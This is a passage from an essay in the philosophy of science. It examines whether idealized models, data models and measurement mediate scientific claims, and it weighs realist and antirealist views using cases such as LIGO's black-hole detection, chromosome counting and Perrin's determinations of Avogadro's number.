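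The philosopher Michael Strevens has a more selective approach, on which a model can explain something despite its falsehoods if these distort only details that make no difference to what it explains. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* presents this as the standard justification of idealization. It works well for the weight of the pendulum's string, but it is less helpful if, as Batterman thinks, some models cannot be separated into true and false parts.

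Scientific realists have to take these problems seriously because they want to say that whole theories are nearly true. The reply to the argument from idealization doesn't depend on solving them, because a statement can contain an approximation and still be literally true, as "The period is within one per cent of 2.006 seconds" is.

### Understanding through falsehoods

Elgin thinks philosophers worry too much about whether idealized descriptions are true. She calls effective models "felicitous falsehoods" because their inaccuracies help people understand things. One example, which she takes from Angela Potochnik's 2017 book, is a model of water dripping from a tap. Near the point where a drop breaks off, physicists treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. The model shows why different liquids have the same shape when they break.

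Potochnik says we need idealization because nature is complex and human minds are limited. Elgin thinks this makes models sound too much like crutches. She argues that too much information can hide a pattern, so even someone who could calculate the motion of every drop in full detail might not notice that gravity makes no difference to the shape, or that many liquids follow the same pattern.

This is a good reason to keep idealized models when more accurate ones are available. But the understanding in this example includes truths about real water, such as that gravity barely affects the shape of a drop as it breaks off. Elgin herself says the regularities that models reveal are real. Her view therefore supports using false models, but not the claim that science arrives only at falsehoods.

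Her strongest case is the Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics, which describes an infinite population that mates at random, without mutation, migration or selection. As she points out, no population is nearly infinite, so it makes little sense to call this an approximation. If a gene has two versions, A and a, with shares p and q, then under the model the next generation has p² with two copies of A, 2pq with one of each, and q² with two copies of a. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.4, the shares are 36, 48 and 16 per cent. Suppose biologists instead find 40, 40 and 20 per cent in a real population with the same p and q. They can conclude that fewer individuals have one of each version than expected under random mating, and look for a cause such as inbreeding. This conclusion is true of the real population, although the model describes no actual population.

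In *Mirrors Without Warnings*, Frigg and Nguyen describe a conflict between three claims: science should accept only what is true, we have to take scientific claims literally, and much of what science rightly accepts is literally false. They read Elgin as giving up the first, while they give up the second themselves, using the idea of a key from their own account of representation. On a map of the world, Chicago and London may be 40 centimetres apart. Taken literally, this is badly wrong, but with a scale of one millimetre to ten miles as the key, the map correctly shows that they are about 4,000 miles apart. A car's wing mirror likewise misleads only drivers who don't know that it makes other cars look further away.

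The margin of error is such a key for the pendulum. A physicist who reads the ideal period as "within one per cent of this" turns a false description into a true one. The danger is that people can rescue almost any model by choosing the key after they know the answer. If the physicist widens the margin after every bad result, the statement will always end up true, but nobody will learn much about the pendulum from it. Settling on one per cent before timing the pendulum avoids this, because the statement could then turn out to be wrong.

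## Whether observation, data and measurement escape models

Reports of what people have seen, counted or measured are the most natural exceptions to the universal claim. An accurate stopwatch, for example, can show whether a real pendulum's period is within one per cent of 2.006 seconds. The mediation reading can hold only if such reports, including stopwatch readings and D'Ancona's market statistics, depend on models.

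### From readings to a result

The idea that theories meet models even in the laboratory goes back to Suppes (1962), in *Models of Data*. His example is an experiment on learning. A person sits at a panel with two keys and presses one of them when a signal light comes on. One of two other lights then comes on, to reinforce one key or the other. According to the theory under test, if the light above a key comes on after someone has pressed that key, the probability of pressing it again becomes

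new probability = (1 − θ) × old probability + θ,

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how fast the person learns. With θ at 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.55.

We cannot compare this theory directly with the experiment, because its models contain infinitely many trials, while the experimenter stops at 600, and θ does not appear in the records. The records also contain only the key and the light for each trial, and omit any noises or bad smells in the room. For Suppes, a record is a model of the data only if it passes statistical tests of whether the lights came on as planned. Their rate should be the same for everyone, steady over time and independent of earlier trials. If the plan is for a light to follow 60 per cent of presses at random, an experimenter who arranges exactly six in every block of ten has not carried it out, because chance would almost never produce such regularity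 in a long run.

These tests check whether the experiment was well run. They don't assume that the learning theory is true, so a record can pass them and still count against the theory. The data depend on some theory, but not necessarily on the one they are used to test.

Later writers usually mean by a data model a cleaned, corrected and summarized version of raw measurements. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, show why scientists need one with the melting point of lead. Even a good thermometer gives slightly different readings each time. Suppose an experimenter gets these eleven, in degrees Celsius (the numbers are invented):

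327.6, 328.4, 327.9, 328.1, 324.1, 327.8, 328.3, 327.7, 328.2, 327.9, 328.1.

The sensor slipped during the fifth measurement, according to the notebook, so the experimenter discards that reading, 324.1 °C. The other ten readings average 328.0 °C. Calibration has shown that this thermometer reads half a degree too high, so the corrected average is 327.5 °C. The standard deviation of the ten readings is 0.26 °C, and dividing it by √10 gives a standard error of 0.08 °C. Ignoring any uncertainty in the calibration, the experimenter can report that lead melts at 327.5 ± 0.1 °C. If the experimenter had kept the discarded reading, the result would have been 327.1 °C.

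None of the eleven readings is 327.5, even after the correction. Bogen and Woodward call the readings data and the melting point a phenomenon. A theory of the structure of lead may explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees, but the theory can't explain why the third reading was 327.9. That reading depended partly on the gap between the sensor and the metal, and on how quickly the observer noticed the melting. Bogen and Woodward conclude that theories typically explain phenomena, and data are evidence for those phenomena.

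Inferring a phenomenon from data relies on a model of the measuring process. Averaging works well if many small, independent causes scatter the readings and are as likely to push them up as down. But "lead melts at 327.5 ± 0.1 °C" is a claim about lead, and it could be false even if the experimenter had averaged the readings perfectly, for example because the lead was impure. D'Ancona's percentages likewise summarize what boats landed, and Pearson worried that, because of the fishing gear, the landings might not reflect what was in the sea.

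### The deer and the graph

Van Fraassen raised a more radical worry about data models in his 2008 book *Scientific Representation*. If a theory's models only have to match structures in the data, an opponent can complain that "the theory does not confront the observable phenomena", only representations of them. Van Fraassen calls this the loss of reality objection and thinks an empiricist must answer it. His constructive empiricism requires belief only about observable things, so it would be undermined if theories confronted only representations of them.

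Nguyen (2016), in *On the pragmatic equivalence between representing data and phenomena*, reconstructs van Fraassen's answer. A scientist has a model of how the deer population around Princeton grows, and the model fits a graph that field workers have compiled from samples. When a philosopher asks whether the model also fits the deer, van Fraassen thinks the scientist can't treat this as a further question without withdrawing the graph. Accepting the graph while doubting that the model fits the deer would amount to saying, "The deer population has grown like this, but I don't believe that it has." As the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out, such a sentence could be true, since people don't believe every truth, but nobody can sensibly assert it. So for the person using the graph, fitting the graph and fitting the deer are equivalent.

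Nguyen objects that people can represent something in a certain way without being committed to believing it is that way. A cartoonist can draw Margaret Thatcher with horns and a tail on commission while admiring her. Scientists also run models on data they don't believe. Climate researchers, for example, have made many predictions from an emissions pathway that, as Nguyen describes it, requires the world to stop emitting greenhouse gases almost at once. Using a graph of the deer to run a model therefore doesn't commit the scientist to believing the graph is accurate.

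Van Fraassen could restrict his answer to scientists who do take their graph to be accurate. Nguyen finds this version plausible, but points out that a scientist can use a model without taking that attitude. The restricted answer also doesn't help the defender of substitution, because a scientist who says the graph is accurate has made a claim about deer. Comparing the model with the graph is the same as comparing it with the population only from that scientist's point of view. A colleague who learns that the field workers missed half the deer can say without paradox that the model fits the graph but not the population.

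Ghins (2011), in *Scientific Representation and Realism*, also rejects van Fraassen's answer and argues that models connect to reality through true judgements that ascribe properties to real things, such as "There were twelve deer in this field at dawn." His answer seems better, provided that people can make at least some of these judgements without relying on another graph.

### Counting chromosomes

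Counts are promising candidates for claims that describe the world without a model. Chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in cells that carry the genes, were hard to count because they crowded together and overlapped under the microscope. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter, working from thin slices of testicular tissue, reported that humans have 48, and textbooks repeated that number for three decades.

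Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan corrected the number in *The Chromosome Number of Man* (1956). At Lund in Sweden, they grew lung cells from human embryos and treated them with colchicine, a drug that halts cells in the middle of division, when the chromosomes are compact. They swelled the cells in a dilute salt solution to spread the chromosomes out, then squashed the cells to lay the chromosomes flat. They could then see the chromosomes separately, and they counted 46.

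Expectation clearly influenced some earlier work. Tjio and Levan mention colleagues who had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes in embryonic liver cells and suspended their study because they couldn't find the other two of the expected 48. This is strong evidence that background beliefs affect what scientists accept as an observation. It is weaker evidence for the mediation reading, since the number 48 was a mistaken belief about human cells, which better slides disproved, and nobody was studying the number in place of the cells.

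The general claim that human cells normally contain 46 chromosomes relied on a handful of embryos to represent humanity, as a defender of mediation can point out. But a sample, unlike a wooden car, is part of what it represents. Charles Ford and John Hamerton soon supported the general claim by finding 23 pairs in testicular cells. The claim "This cell contains 46 chromosomes" doesn't depend on the sample. Establishing it takes a microscope, skilled preparation and some knowledge of what chromosomes look like, but it is hard to find a model in that procedure unless every technique counts as one.

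### A second that no clock contains

Measuring time needs far more modelling. Since 1967 the second has officially been defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation that corresponds to a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom. No clock contains the atom this definition describes. According to the Innovation and Technology Commission's *Time (the second, s)*, the responsible international committee added in 1997 that the atom is at rest at a temperature of absolute zero.

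A caesium fountain clock tosses a cloud of very cold atoms up through a chamber of microwaves and lets it fall back. Scientific American's *Is It Time to Redefine Time?* describes the American clock NIST-F4, which has four layers of magnetic shielding. Shielding doesn't remove every disturbance. Heat radiation from walls at room temperature lowers the atoms' frequency by about 1.7 parts in 10¹⁴, or half a microsecond a year. Physicists also deliberately add a weak magnetic field to separate the transition they want from its neighbours, and have to correct for its effect.

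The atoms' motion requires a correction from special relativity, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in BIPM's *SI Brochure* (2019). The brochure also warns that it is wrong to correct for local gravity when producing a second in a laboratory, because the definition applies to time as it passes there. International time, however, refers to sea level. A clock 1,650 metres up, roughly the altitude of Boulder in Colorado, runs fast relative to it by about

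gh/c² = (9.8 × 1,650)/(3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹³,

where h is the altitude and c the speed of light. This comes to 5.7 microseconds a year, and timekeepers have to allow for it when they use the clock to steer international time.

No one can check these corrections against an ideal clock, because none exists. The philosopher Eran Tal explains in *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2011, online 2022) that physicists instead compare real clocks with one another, using a model of each. Each model predicts how far disturbances push its clock from the ideal. If two clocks still disagree by more than their stated uncertainties after correction, at least one of the models is wrong.

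Tal also argues that the definition alone doesn't completely determine what "second" refers to, and that idealized models help to determine it by linking the definition to actual clocks. This is the strongest argument from measurement for the universal claim, because it makes models part of a measurement's meaning as well as part of the evidence for it. But a claim can use an ideal standard without being about that standard. "Anna is taller than the average Norwegian" is about Anna's height, even though it compares her with someone who doesn't exist. Similarly, "this pendulum takes 2.02 seconds" is about a real swing, even though it compares that swing with an ideal unit.

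Tal's *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports this reading. On model-based accounts of measurement, an indication is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object, such as that its mass is 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68 per cent. The same indications can yield different outcomes under different models of the measurement. For example, a metal rod expands when it warms up, so a surveyor who ignores its temperature will get a different length from one who corrects for it.

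This freedom has limits, since model-based accounts also require outcomes to agree across different instruments, environments and models. Realists about measurement add that accuracy and error would make little sense if quantities had no values apart from the procedures for measuring them. That argument is persuasive in the surveyor's case, because the wall stays the same size when the rod expands.

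### A signal from two black holes

The gravitational-wave signal GW150914 is a much harder case, because nobody could see, touch or visit its source. Gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime. On 14 September 2015 one reached the two detectors of LIGO, an observatory with sites at Hanford and Livingston in the United States. Each detector sends laser light along two perpendicular arms four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the difference between the arms' lengths by

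ΔL = hL,

where L is the length of an arm and h is the strain, which measures the strength of the wave. With h at 10⁻²¹, the change is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a hundredth of the width of a proton.

Elder (2024), in *On the “Direct Detection” of Gravitational Waves*, describes how physicists found such a small signal in noisy data. They compared the data with about 250,000 templates, waveforms calculated in advance for possible sources, and looked for matches at both detectors. To find out how often noise alone would produce such a match, they shifted one detector's data by a tenth of a second and searched again. A real wave takes at most a hundredth of a second to travel between the detectors, so any match in the shifted data had to be a coincidence. Repeating this with about 14 million shifts of 16 days of data gave the equivalent of 608,000 years of noise. The physicists estimated that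 noise would produce a false alarm as strong as GW150914 less than once in 203,000 years, a significance of more than 5.1 standard deviations.

The first alert came from a search that used no templates, although templates seem to support the mediation reading. Patton (2020) writes that the methods for detecting gravitational waves first require models of candidate waveforms, but this search looked for bursts of extra power that appeared in both detectors together. It raised the alert within about three minutes. As Twilley recounts in *How the First Gravitational Waves Were Found*, Marco Drago, a young physicist in Hannover, then saw the signal as a squiggle on a screen. The search gave a significance of 4.6 standard deviations. It still needed a calibrated instrument and an estimate of the noise, but it didn't need a model of two black holes.

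The masses of the black holes did need one. As two bodies spiral together, the frequency f of their waves rises, and general relativity relates the rate of the rise, f′, to a combination of their masses called the chirp mass:

chirp mass = (c³/G) × [(5/96) × π^(−8/3) × f^(−11/3) × f′]^(3/5).

The masses can't be worked out from the signal without general relativity or some rival theory that connects waves to masses. In general relativity, a wave that has reached 50 hertz and is rising at 285 hertz per second implies a chirp mass of about 30 suns. The two bodies must then total at least 69 suns, the figure if they are equally heavy. The expansion of the universe stretches the wave and makes the masses seem about nine per cent too large. After fitting the whole signal and allowing for this, the team arrived at masses of about 36 and 29 suns, with 62 left after the merger and 3 radiated away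 as waves.

### What made the detection direct

The LIGO team called GW150914 the first direct detection of gravitational waves, although its members disagreed about the word "direct". Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor had earlier discovered a pulsar orbiting another star. The timing of its regular radio pulses later showed that the orbit was shrinking at the rate expected if the pair were losing energy to gravitational waves. Taylor doubted that LIGO's long chain of electronics and calculations was any more direct than the pulsar timing. After a poll, the team kept "direct" out of the discovery paper's title but allowed it in the text.

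According to Elder, LIGO's evidence for gravitational waves differs from Hulse and Taylor's in what the instruments measure and why people trust the result. LIGO's raw data are values of the strain, a property of the wave. Hulse and Taylor's data were arrival times of radio pulses, and they needed a model of a distant pair of stars to infer gravitational waves from them. The radio evidence would have been the same even if the waves from that pair had never reached the Earth.

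Elder rejects the idea that the pair of stars is part of a larger detector, because physicists built LIGO, calibrated it and tested it with fake signals, but can't do any of this to a pulsar. By the same standard, LIGO detected the waves directly but the black holes only indirectly, even though the discovery paper claims a direct observation of their merger. Elder doesn't regard direct detections as inherently better, since a good model of a distant system may deserve more trust than a poor model of an instrument.

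The philosopher Dudley Shapere proposed a more generous standard in 1982. On his definition, people directly observe something when information travels from it to a suitable receptor without interference. Physicists can therefore directly observe the centre of the sun using neutrinos, which pass through matter almost undisturbed, but not using light, which the sun's outer layers scatter. Observation of the merger also meets this standard, since gravitational waves cross space almost unhindered. But physicists need theories of the source, the transmission and the receptor to know that the standard is met, so even an observation that is direct in Shapere's sense depends on theory, and often on models.

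A louder signal let physicists test some of the models behind the inferred masses. GW250114 arrived on 14 January 2025 from a pair of black holes similar to GW150914's, and it stood out from the noise about three times as clearly. This allowed the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations to analyse the waves from before the merger separately from the fading vibrations of the black hole that it left. They estimated that the combined surface area of the black holes grew from about 240,000 to about 400,000 square kilometres, consistent with Stephen Hawking's theorem that this area can't shrink. They also picked out two tones in the vibrations and found that both fitted a single mass and spin, as general relativity predicts. These estimates also rely on relativity, but the tones could still have failed to fit.

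### Depending on a model and being about one

The evidence that a black hole of 36 solar masses merged with another depends on general relativity, but the claim itself is about the black holes, just as the visitor's claim is about the Underground. A mistake in the templates would weaken the evidence for the merger, but the claim would be false only if no such merger had taken place.

The mediation reading is therefore right about much measurement, and more precise or remote measurements usually take more models. But it is wrong as a claim about all of science. The search without templates needed less modelling than the masses did, and the count of chromosomes in a single cell needed hardly any. Widening "model" to cover microscopes and trained eyesight would make the claim trivial. Some reports must also come before any data model, because a data model summarizes earlier records. Someone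 had to read the display and write down 328.4 before the experimenter could average the readings for lead.

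## Instrumentalism, empiricism and realism about successful models

Philosophers disagree about how much to believe when a model works well but describes things that nobody can see. This disagreement is easy to confuse with the one about whether science describes the world at all. Someone can know, for example, that a claim is about two black holes without knowing whether to believe it.

### Four attitudes to a theory that works

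The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach held a strict form of instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, Mach thought science aims at economy of thought, a compact way of organizing what people observe, and that its theories have no literal significance. On this view, molecules are like lines of latitude, which help sailors navigate but are not physical objects. The French physicist Pierre Duhem was only partly an instrumentalist. He wanted physicists to organize phenomena mathematically and stop looking for hidden causes, but he thought a good organization reflects a hidden order in things.

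Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism differs from both. He reads theories literally, so "there are atoms" is true only if there are atoms. But a scientist who accepts atomic theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. *Saving the appearances*, in the London Review of Books, points out that most earlier opponents of realism had rejected the literal reading.

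Doubting a theory is therefore different from denying that it describes anything. People who are undecided about life on Mars understand the claim that it exists but withhold belief. Constructive empiricists do the same with claims about electrons. They can't accept the substitution reading, because if the theory of electrons were only about models, it would contain no claims about unobservable things for them to be undecided about.

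Critics object that the line between observable and unobservable is vague, since people see a hair with the naked eye, a cell with a simple microscope and a virus only with an electron microscope. Van Fraassen replies that a vague line can still have clear cases on both sides. Another objection is that empirical adequacy also goes beyond the evidence. Van Fraassen (2008) acknowledges in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* that a theory is empirically adequate only if no phenomenon anywhere in the history of the universe contradicts it. Constructive empiricists therefore still risk being wrong, though less than realists do.

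Scientific realists are more optimistic. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, sums up their view as "science seeks the truth and sometimes finds it".

Stephen Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow proposed model-dependent realism in their 2010 book *The Grand Design*. They hold that it makes no sense to ask whether a model is true to reality, only whether it agrees with observation. If two models agree with observation equally well, they consider neither more real than the other. They imagine a goldfish in a round bowl that sees objects outside move along curves, while we see them move in straight lines. The goldfish could work out laws for those curves and correctly predict how the objects move.

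The goldfish example doesn't require more than one reality. Anyone who knows the shape of the bowl can convert the goldfish's description into ours, much as people convert Fahrenheit into Celsius. And a model agrees with observation only if the object turns up where the model predicts, which is a plain claim about the object.

| Position | What "there are atoms" means | What accepting it involves |
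|---|---|---|
| Strict instrumentalism | Nothing literally true or false about hidden things | Using it to organize and predict observations |
| Constructive empiricism | That there are atoms | Believing that atomic theory is right about everything observable |
| Scientific realism | That there are atoms | Believing that there are atoms |
| Model-dependent realism | That a model containing atoms fits what people observe | Using the model wherever it fits |

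### Whether success is evidence of truth

The best-known argument for realism comes from Hilary Putnam. In a sentence from 1975 that *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* quotes, Putnam calls realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". The argument has three premises:

1. The best scientific theories make many accurate predictions, including some that nobody would otherwise have expected.
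2. If these theories were not at least approximately true, their accuracy would be an enormous coincidence.
3. We should not accept an enormous coincidence when we have a better explanation.
4. So these theories are probably at least approximately true.

Van Fraassen attacks the second premise with a comparison to natural selection. Scientists drop theories that fail, so we should expect the surviving ones to succeed. This explains why textbooks contain successful theories, but not why one of those theories predicts things that played no part in its selection. Similarly, a shop may sell only clocks that kept good time last year, but to explain why one of them still keeps good time, we have to look at its mechanism. Realists say that a theory's truth explains its continued success in the same way.

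A more damaging reply, which Magnus and Callender discuss in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, is that the argument ignores how common true theories are to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists could propose 1,000 theories in some field and that ten are true. All ten succeed, and so do five per cent of the false ones, by luck. Only one in six of the roughly 60 successful theories is then true. If 500 of the 1,000 were true and the success rates stayed the same, 95 per cent of the successful theories would be true. Nobody knows which case is closer to the real one, so success alone cannot show that a theory is probably true.

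### Successful theories that scientists abandoned

Opponents of realism appeal to history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* calls their argument the pessimistic induction, and people usually trace it to a 1981 paper by Larry Laudan:

1. Many past theories were successful but false, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and theories of light that relied on an ether.
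2. Present theories are successful in the same way.
3. So present theories are probably false too.

In *Scientific Realism*, Lyons instead reads Laudan's paper as using caloric and the ether as counterexamples to Putnam's second premise, since they show that a false theory can succeed without a miracle. On this reading, the argument doesn't need a prediction about today's theories. However, Lyons notes that Laudan explicitly endorsed the induction in 1977 and 1983.

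Magnus and Callender's point about probability also weakens the induction. In the first invented example, about 50 false theories succeed, enough to make a long list. But success is still good evidence there, because it raises a theory's chance of being true from one in a hundred to one in six.

The best reply to the second premise is that present theories often have much stronger evidence than the abandoned ones had. Norton's *Small-r realism* (2026) objects that people who rely on the induction dismiss this evidence without examining it. Norton accepts that some well-supported claims will fail, and compares science to a 20-year-old American, who has on average 20,319 days left to live. If the American infers each morning that they won't die that day, they will be wrong only once. The comparison is too favorable to science, whose theories have failed more often than that, but it shows that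 an occasional failure is no reason to distrust every inference of the same kind.

Other realists say we should believe only the parts of a theory that produced its success, because those parts tend to survive. Structural realists, for example, believe only the theory's structure. Norton objects that nobody can reliably identify these parts in advance, and that even hindsight may not be enough. His example is the French engineer Sadi Carnot's 1824 work on heat engines, which reached lasting results while treating heat as a fluid.

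Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* focuses on past theorists rather than past theories. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. In the past they repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. Nineteenth-century theorists of heredity, for instance, did not conceive of modern genetics. Stanford sees no reason to think today's scientists are better at this, and concludes that their fundamental theories probably have good rivals that nobody has thought of.

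The possibility of theories nobody has thought of is more worrying for some claims than others, depending on how specific they are. A detailed theory of heredity has countless possible rivals, but the claim that matter consists of separate particles has only one, which is that it doesn't. Every theory of matter nobody has thought of must fall on one side or the other, so evidence against continuous matter would support the particle claim whatever theories are proposed later.

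### Counting molecules

At the end of the nineteenth century, some scientists still opposed atomic theory. According to *Brownian Motion*, an editorial note in Einstein's collected papers, they included the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Georg Helm, who thought energy was more fundamental.

The doubters had scientific reasons as well as philosophical ones. If a gas consists of molecules with n independent ways of moving, the heat needed to warm it at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume, should be

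(n + 2)/n.

For smooth, hard spheres n is 3, so the ratio should be about 1.67, but experiments gave 1.4. Van Fraassen quotes James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 verdict that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". If n is 5, the ratio is right, but that means the molecules don't vibrate, and the light that gases emit seemed to show that they do.

The French physicist Jean Perrin approached the question by trying to find Avogadro's constant, N, the number of molecules in 18 grams of water or in the corresponding weight of any other substance. He used Brownian motion, the endless jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid. In *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (1910), he assumed that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule, as if it were a very large one. He admitted that this was a hypothesis, but thought it plausible enough to test.

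Einstein had derived a formula for how far such grains drift:

average squared drift along a line = RTt/(3πηaN).

Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, t the time, η the viscosity of the liquid and a the radius of a grain. People can measure everything in the formula except N. In one series, Perrin's student Chaudesaigues followed 50 resin grains with a radius of 0.212 micrometres in water at 17 °C. Over 30 seconds their average squared drift was 50.2 square micrometres, which gives an N of about 6.6 × 10²³. The formula could have failed this test. Victor Henri had earlier measured grains drifting nearly three times as far as the formula predicted, and French physicists had quickly concluded that something was wrong with Einstein's theory.

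Radioactivity gives N in an entirely different way. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger had found that a gram of radium emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ alpha particles a second. Bertram Boltwood's work implied that half of any amount of radium decays in about 2,000 years, so that a fraction of 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹ of its atoms decays each second. If each decay releases one particle, the gram contains

3.4 × 10¹⁰ / (1.09 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 3.12 × 10²¹ atoms.

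Multiplying by radium's atomic weight, which Perrin took as 226.5, gives 7.06 × 10²³. Perrin collected these results and others in a table, from which the following come:

| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Thinning of resin grains with height in water | 7.05 |
| Drift of the grains | 7.15 |
| Rotation of the grains | 6.5 |
| Electric charge of alpha particles | 6.2 |
| Rate at which radium decays | 7.05 |
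| Helium that radium produces | 7.1 |
| Heat radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |

The modern value is 6.02, so Perrin's preferred figure of 7.05 was about 17 per cent too high, and the clustering of results around 7.1 was partly luck. But even rough agreement is remarkable, because if there were no molecules to count, it would be hard to explain why experiments on resin grains and radium give numbers of similar size.

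Guttmann quotes Ostwald conceding in 1909 that scientists now had "experimental proof of the discrete or granular nature of matter". Ostwald credited the Brownian experiments and J. J. Thomson's counting of electrically charged particles in gases. Einstein later wrote that the results had convinced both Ostwald and Mach, but *Brownian Motion* reports that Mach was still dismissing the kinetic theory as "hypothetical-fictive physics" in 1910.

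### What the agreement proves

Van Fraassen thinks realists misdescribe what Perrin did. Each measurement yields a value of N only with the help of the theory, including the assumption that a grain behaves like a large molecule. Perrin also modelled molecules as perfectly hard, elastic spheres, which physicists already had good reason to reject, so the experiments can't have shown that this theory was true. On van Fraassen's account, the experiments gave the theory empirical grounding, meaning that physicists could now determine all its important quantities by measurement, and different measurements agreed. This made it reasonable to keep modelling matter as atoms, but he thinks it did not oblige anyone to believe that atoms exist.

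He is right about the hard spheres, but the claim that "a gram of water contains between 3 and 4 × 10²² separate molecules" implies nothing about their hardness. Perrin's figure and the modern one both fall in this range, and the claim still held after quantum theory replaced the hard-sphere model.

Van Fraassen also points to a passage in which Perrin shows how to avoid mentioning molecules. If one law gives N = f, where f contains only things people can measure, and another gives N = g, then

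f = g.

This equation connects, say, resin grains with radium, and it no longer contains N. Thirteen ways of finding N would give twelve such equations, each linking phenomena that seem unrelated. An instrumentalist could keep these equations and forget about molecules, but the claim that matter contains a definite number of molecules explains all twelve.

Van Fraassen can answer that a good explanation need not be true. Norton agrees but thinks the objection fails, because scientific claims are not supported by their explanatory power alone. That seems right about Perrin, whose measurements agreed with each other when they might not have.

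The philosopher Penelope Maddy, whom van Fraassen quotes, says that after Einstein and Perrin the claim that there are atoms "graduated to another status". The evidence for this claim had changed, but no model had turned into a claim. "There are atoms" was already a claim about matter when Ostwald spent years denying it, whereas nobody can deny a model such as a wooden car. The hard spheres were still a model after the evidence changed.

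### Using electrons as tools

In his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking bases belief in unobservable things on what experimenters can do with them. He describes physicists at Stanford who changed the charge on a superconducting metal ball by spraying it with electrons and with positrons, their positively charged counterparts. He concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real". His position, called entity realism, is that we should believe in the things that experimenters routinely use to produce effects, but not in the theories about them. Atoms also meet this standard, since researchers at IBM spelled the company's name in 1989 by pushing 35 xenon atoms into place one by one.

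Entity realism handles changes of theory well, because physicists can go on spraying electrons while they revise their account of what electrons are. But it is too strict as a general test of what exists, since nobody can use the black holes that produced GW150914 to do anything. It can also mislead, as when eighteenth-century chemists turned ores into metals by heating them with charcoal and thought they were transferring phlogiston. Experimenters also need some theory. To know that they are spraying electrons, they need to believe a few things about electrons, such as that they carry negative charge.

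### Two pictures of the nucleus

Sometimes two successful models describe the same thing in conflicting ways. The liquid-drop model treats an atomic nucleus as a drop in which each proton or neutron interacts strongly with its neighbours. The shell model treats each particle as moving almost independently in its own orbit. The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued that these descriptions contradict each other, although both models make good predictions.

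In the liquid-drop model, the energy needed to pull apart a nucleus with Z protons and A particles in all, in millions of electronvolts, is roughly

15.8A − 18.3A^(2/3) − 0.714Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − 23.2(A − 2Z)²/A + 12/√A.

The first term reflects the attraction between neighbours. The next two allow for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and for the electric repulsion between protons. The fourth lowers the total when the numbers of protons and neutrons are unequal. The last, in the form given here, adds a small amount for pairing when both numbers are even. For lead-208, with 82 protons and 126 neutrons, the formula gives 1,628.5 MeV. The measured value is 1,636.4 MeV, so the formula is right to within half a per cent, but it misses some extra stability. The shell model explains this stability, because 82 and 126 are both "magic numbers", at which the particles exactly fill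 a set of orbits.

The two models can't both be the whole truth about the nucleus, but physicists don't need to treat either that way. Quantum theory forbids two protons or two neutrons from occupying the same state. This blocks most collisions inside a nucleus, so its particles can move almost freely even though they attract one another strongly. The models therefore distort the nucleus in different ways, but the claims physicists draw from them can be true together. For example, lead-208 takes about 1,636 million electronvolts to pull apart, and its orbits are full.

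Perspectivists such as Giere draw a more general conclusion, that scientists can say only how things are according to a particular theory or instrument. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), Giere compared science with colour vision. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor and some have only two, but neither group sees the one correct set of colours. Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022), whose cases include nuclear models, gives the world a larger role. Massimi argues that scientists use several models to explore what is possible for a target, and that people working in one perspective can assess claims made in another.

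The main objection to perspectivism is a dilemma. If "The nucleus behaves like a drop when it splits" is true for everyone, whichever model they use, then it is an ordinary fact about nuclei, and perspectivism adds little to realism. If it is true only for users of the liquid-drop model, then perspectivists have given up the realist idea that the truth of a claim about the nucleus depends on the nucleus itself. Norton reads perspectival realism in the second way and classes it as a form of antirealism. Massimi's version seems closer to the first, because one perspective can correct another only if the same nucleus determines whether each is right.

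### Whether physics should aim to represent the world

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 72 per cent of academic philosophers favoured scientific realism and 15 per cent antirealism. In a later work also called *Scientific Realism*, Lyons (2025) describes realism as the default position of many and says that realists often assume scientists share it.

The majority view rests on the assumption that physics aims to represent a world independent of those who study it. Frank and colleagues challenged this assumption in September 2026. They draw on Niels Bohr, who argued that a measurement always disturbs what it measures. Classical physicists assumed that they could subtract the disturbance as precisely as they liked, but quantum theory limits this precision. Frank and colleagues conclude from this that no theory can mirror the system as it is in itself, and that a theory's mathematics is useful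 mainly for making predictions.

They favour approaches such as QBism, on which a quantum state expresses what its user should expect to experience after taking an action. They also reject the label of instrumentalism, despite the resemblance, because they think instrumentalists start from the same gulf between observer and world as realists do and merely give up on crossing it. They extend the lesson to all of science and treat the classical separation of observer and system as an idealization.

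The extension is much less convincing than the argument about quantum physics. The limit that Bohr described matters a great deal for an electron, but it makes no difference to whether a cell has 46 chromosomes or 48. Frank and colleagues also point out that many metrologists, the specialists in measurement, now aim for agreement between different methods and no longer speak of approaching a hidden true value. Perrin found just this kind of agreement, and the realist asks why the methods agreed. Frank and colleagues grant that even in the quantum case, experimenters can choose to measure momentum instead of position but cannot choose the value they get. A report of that value is partly about the experiment they chose and partly about the world.

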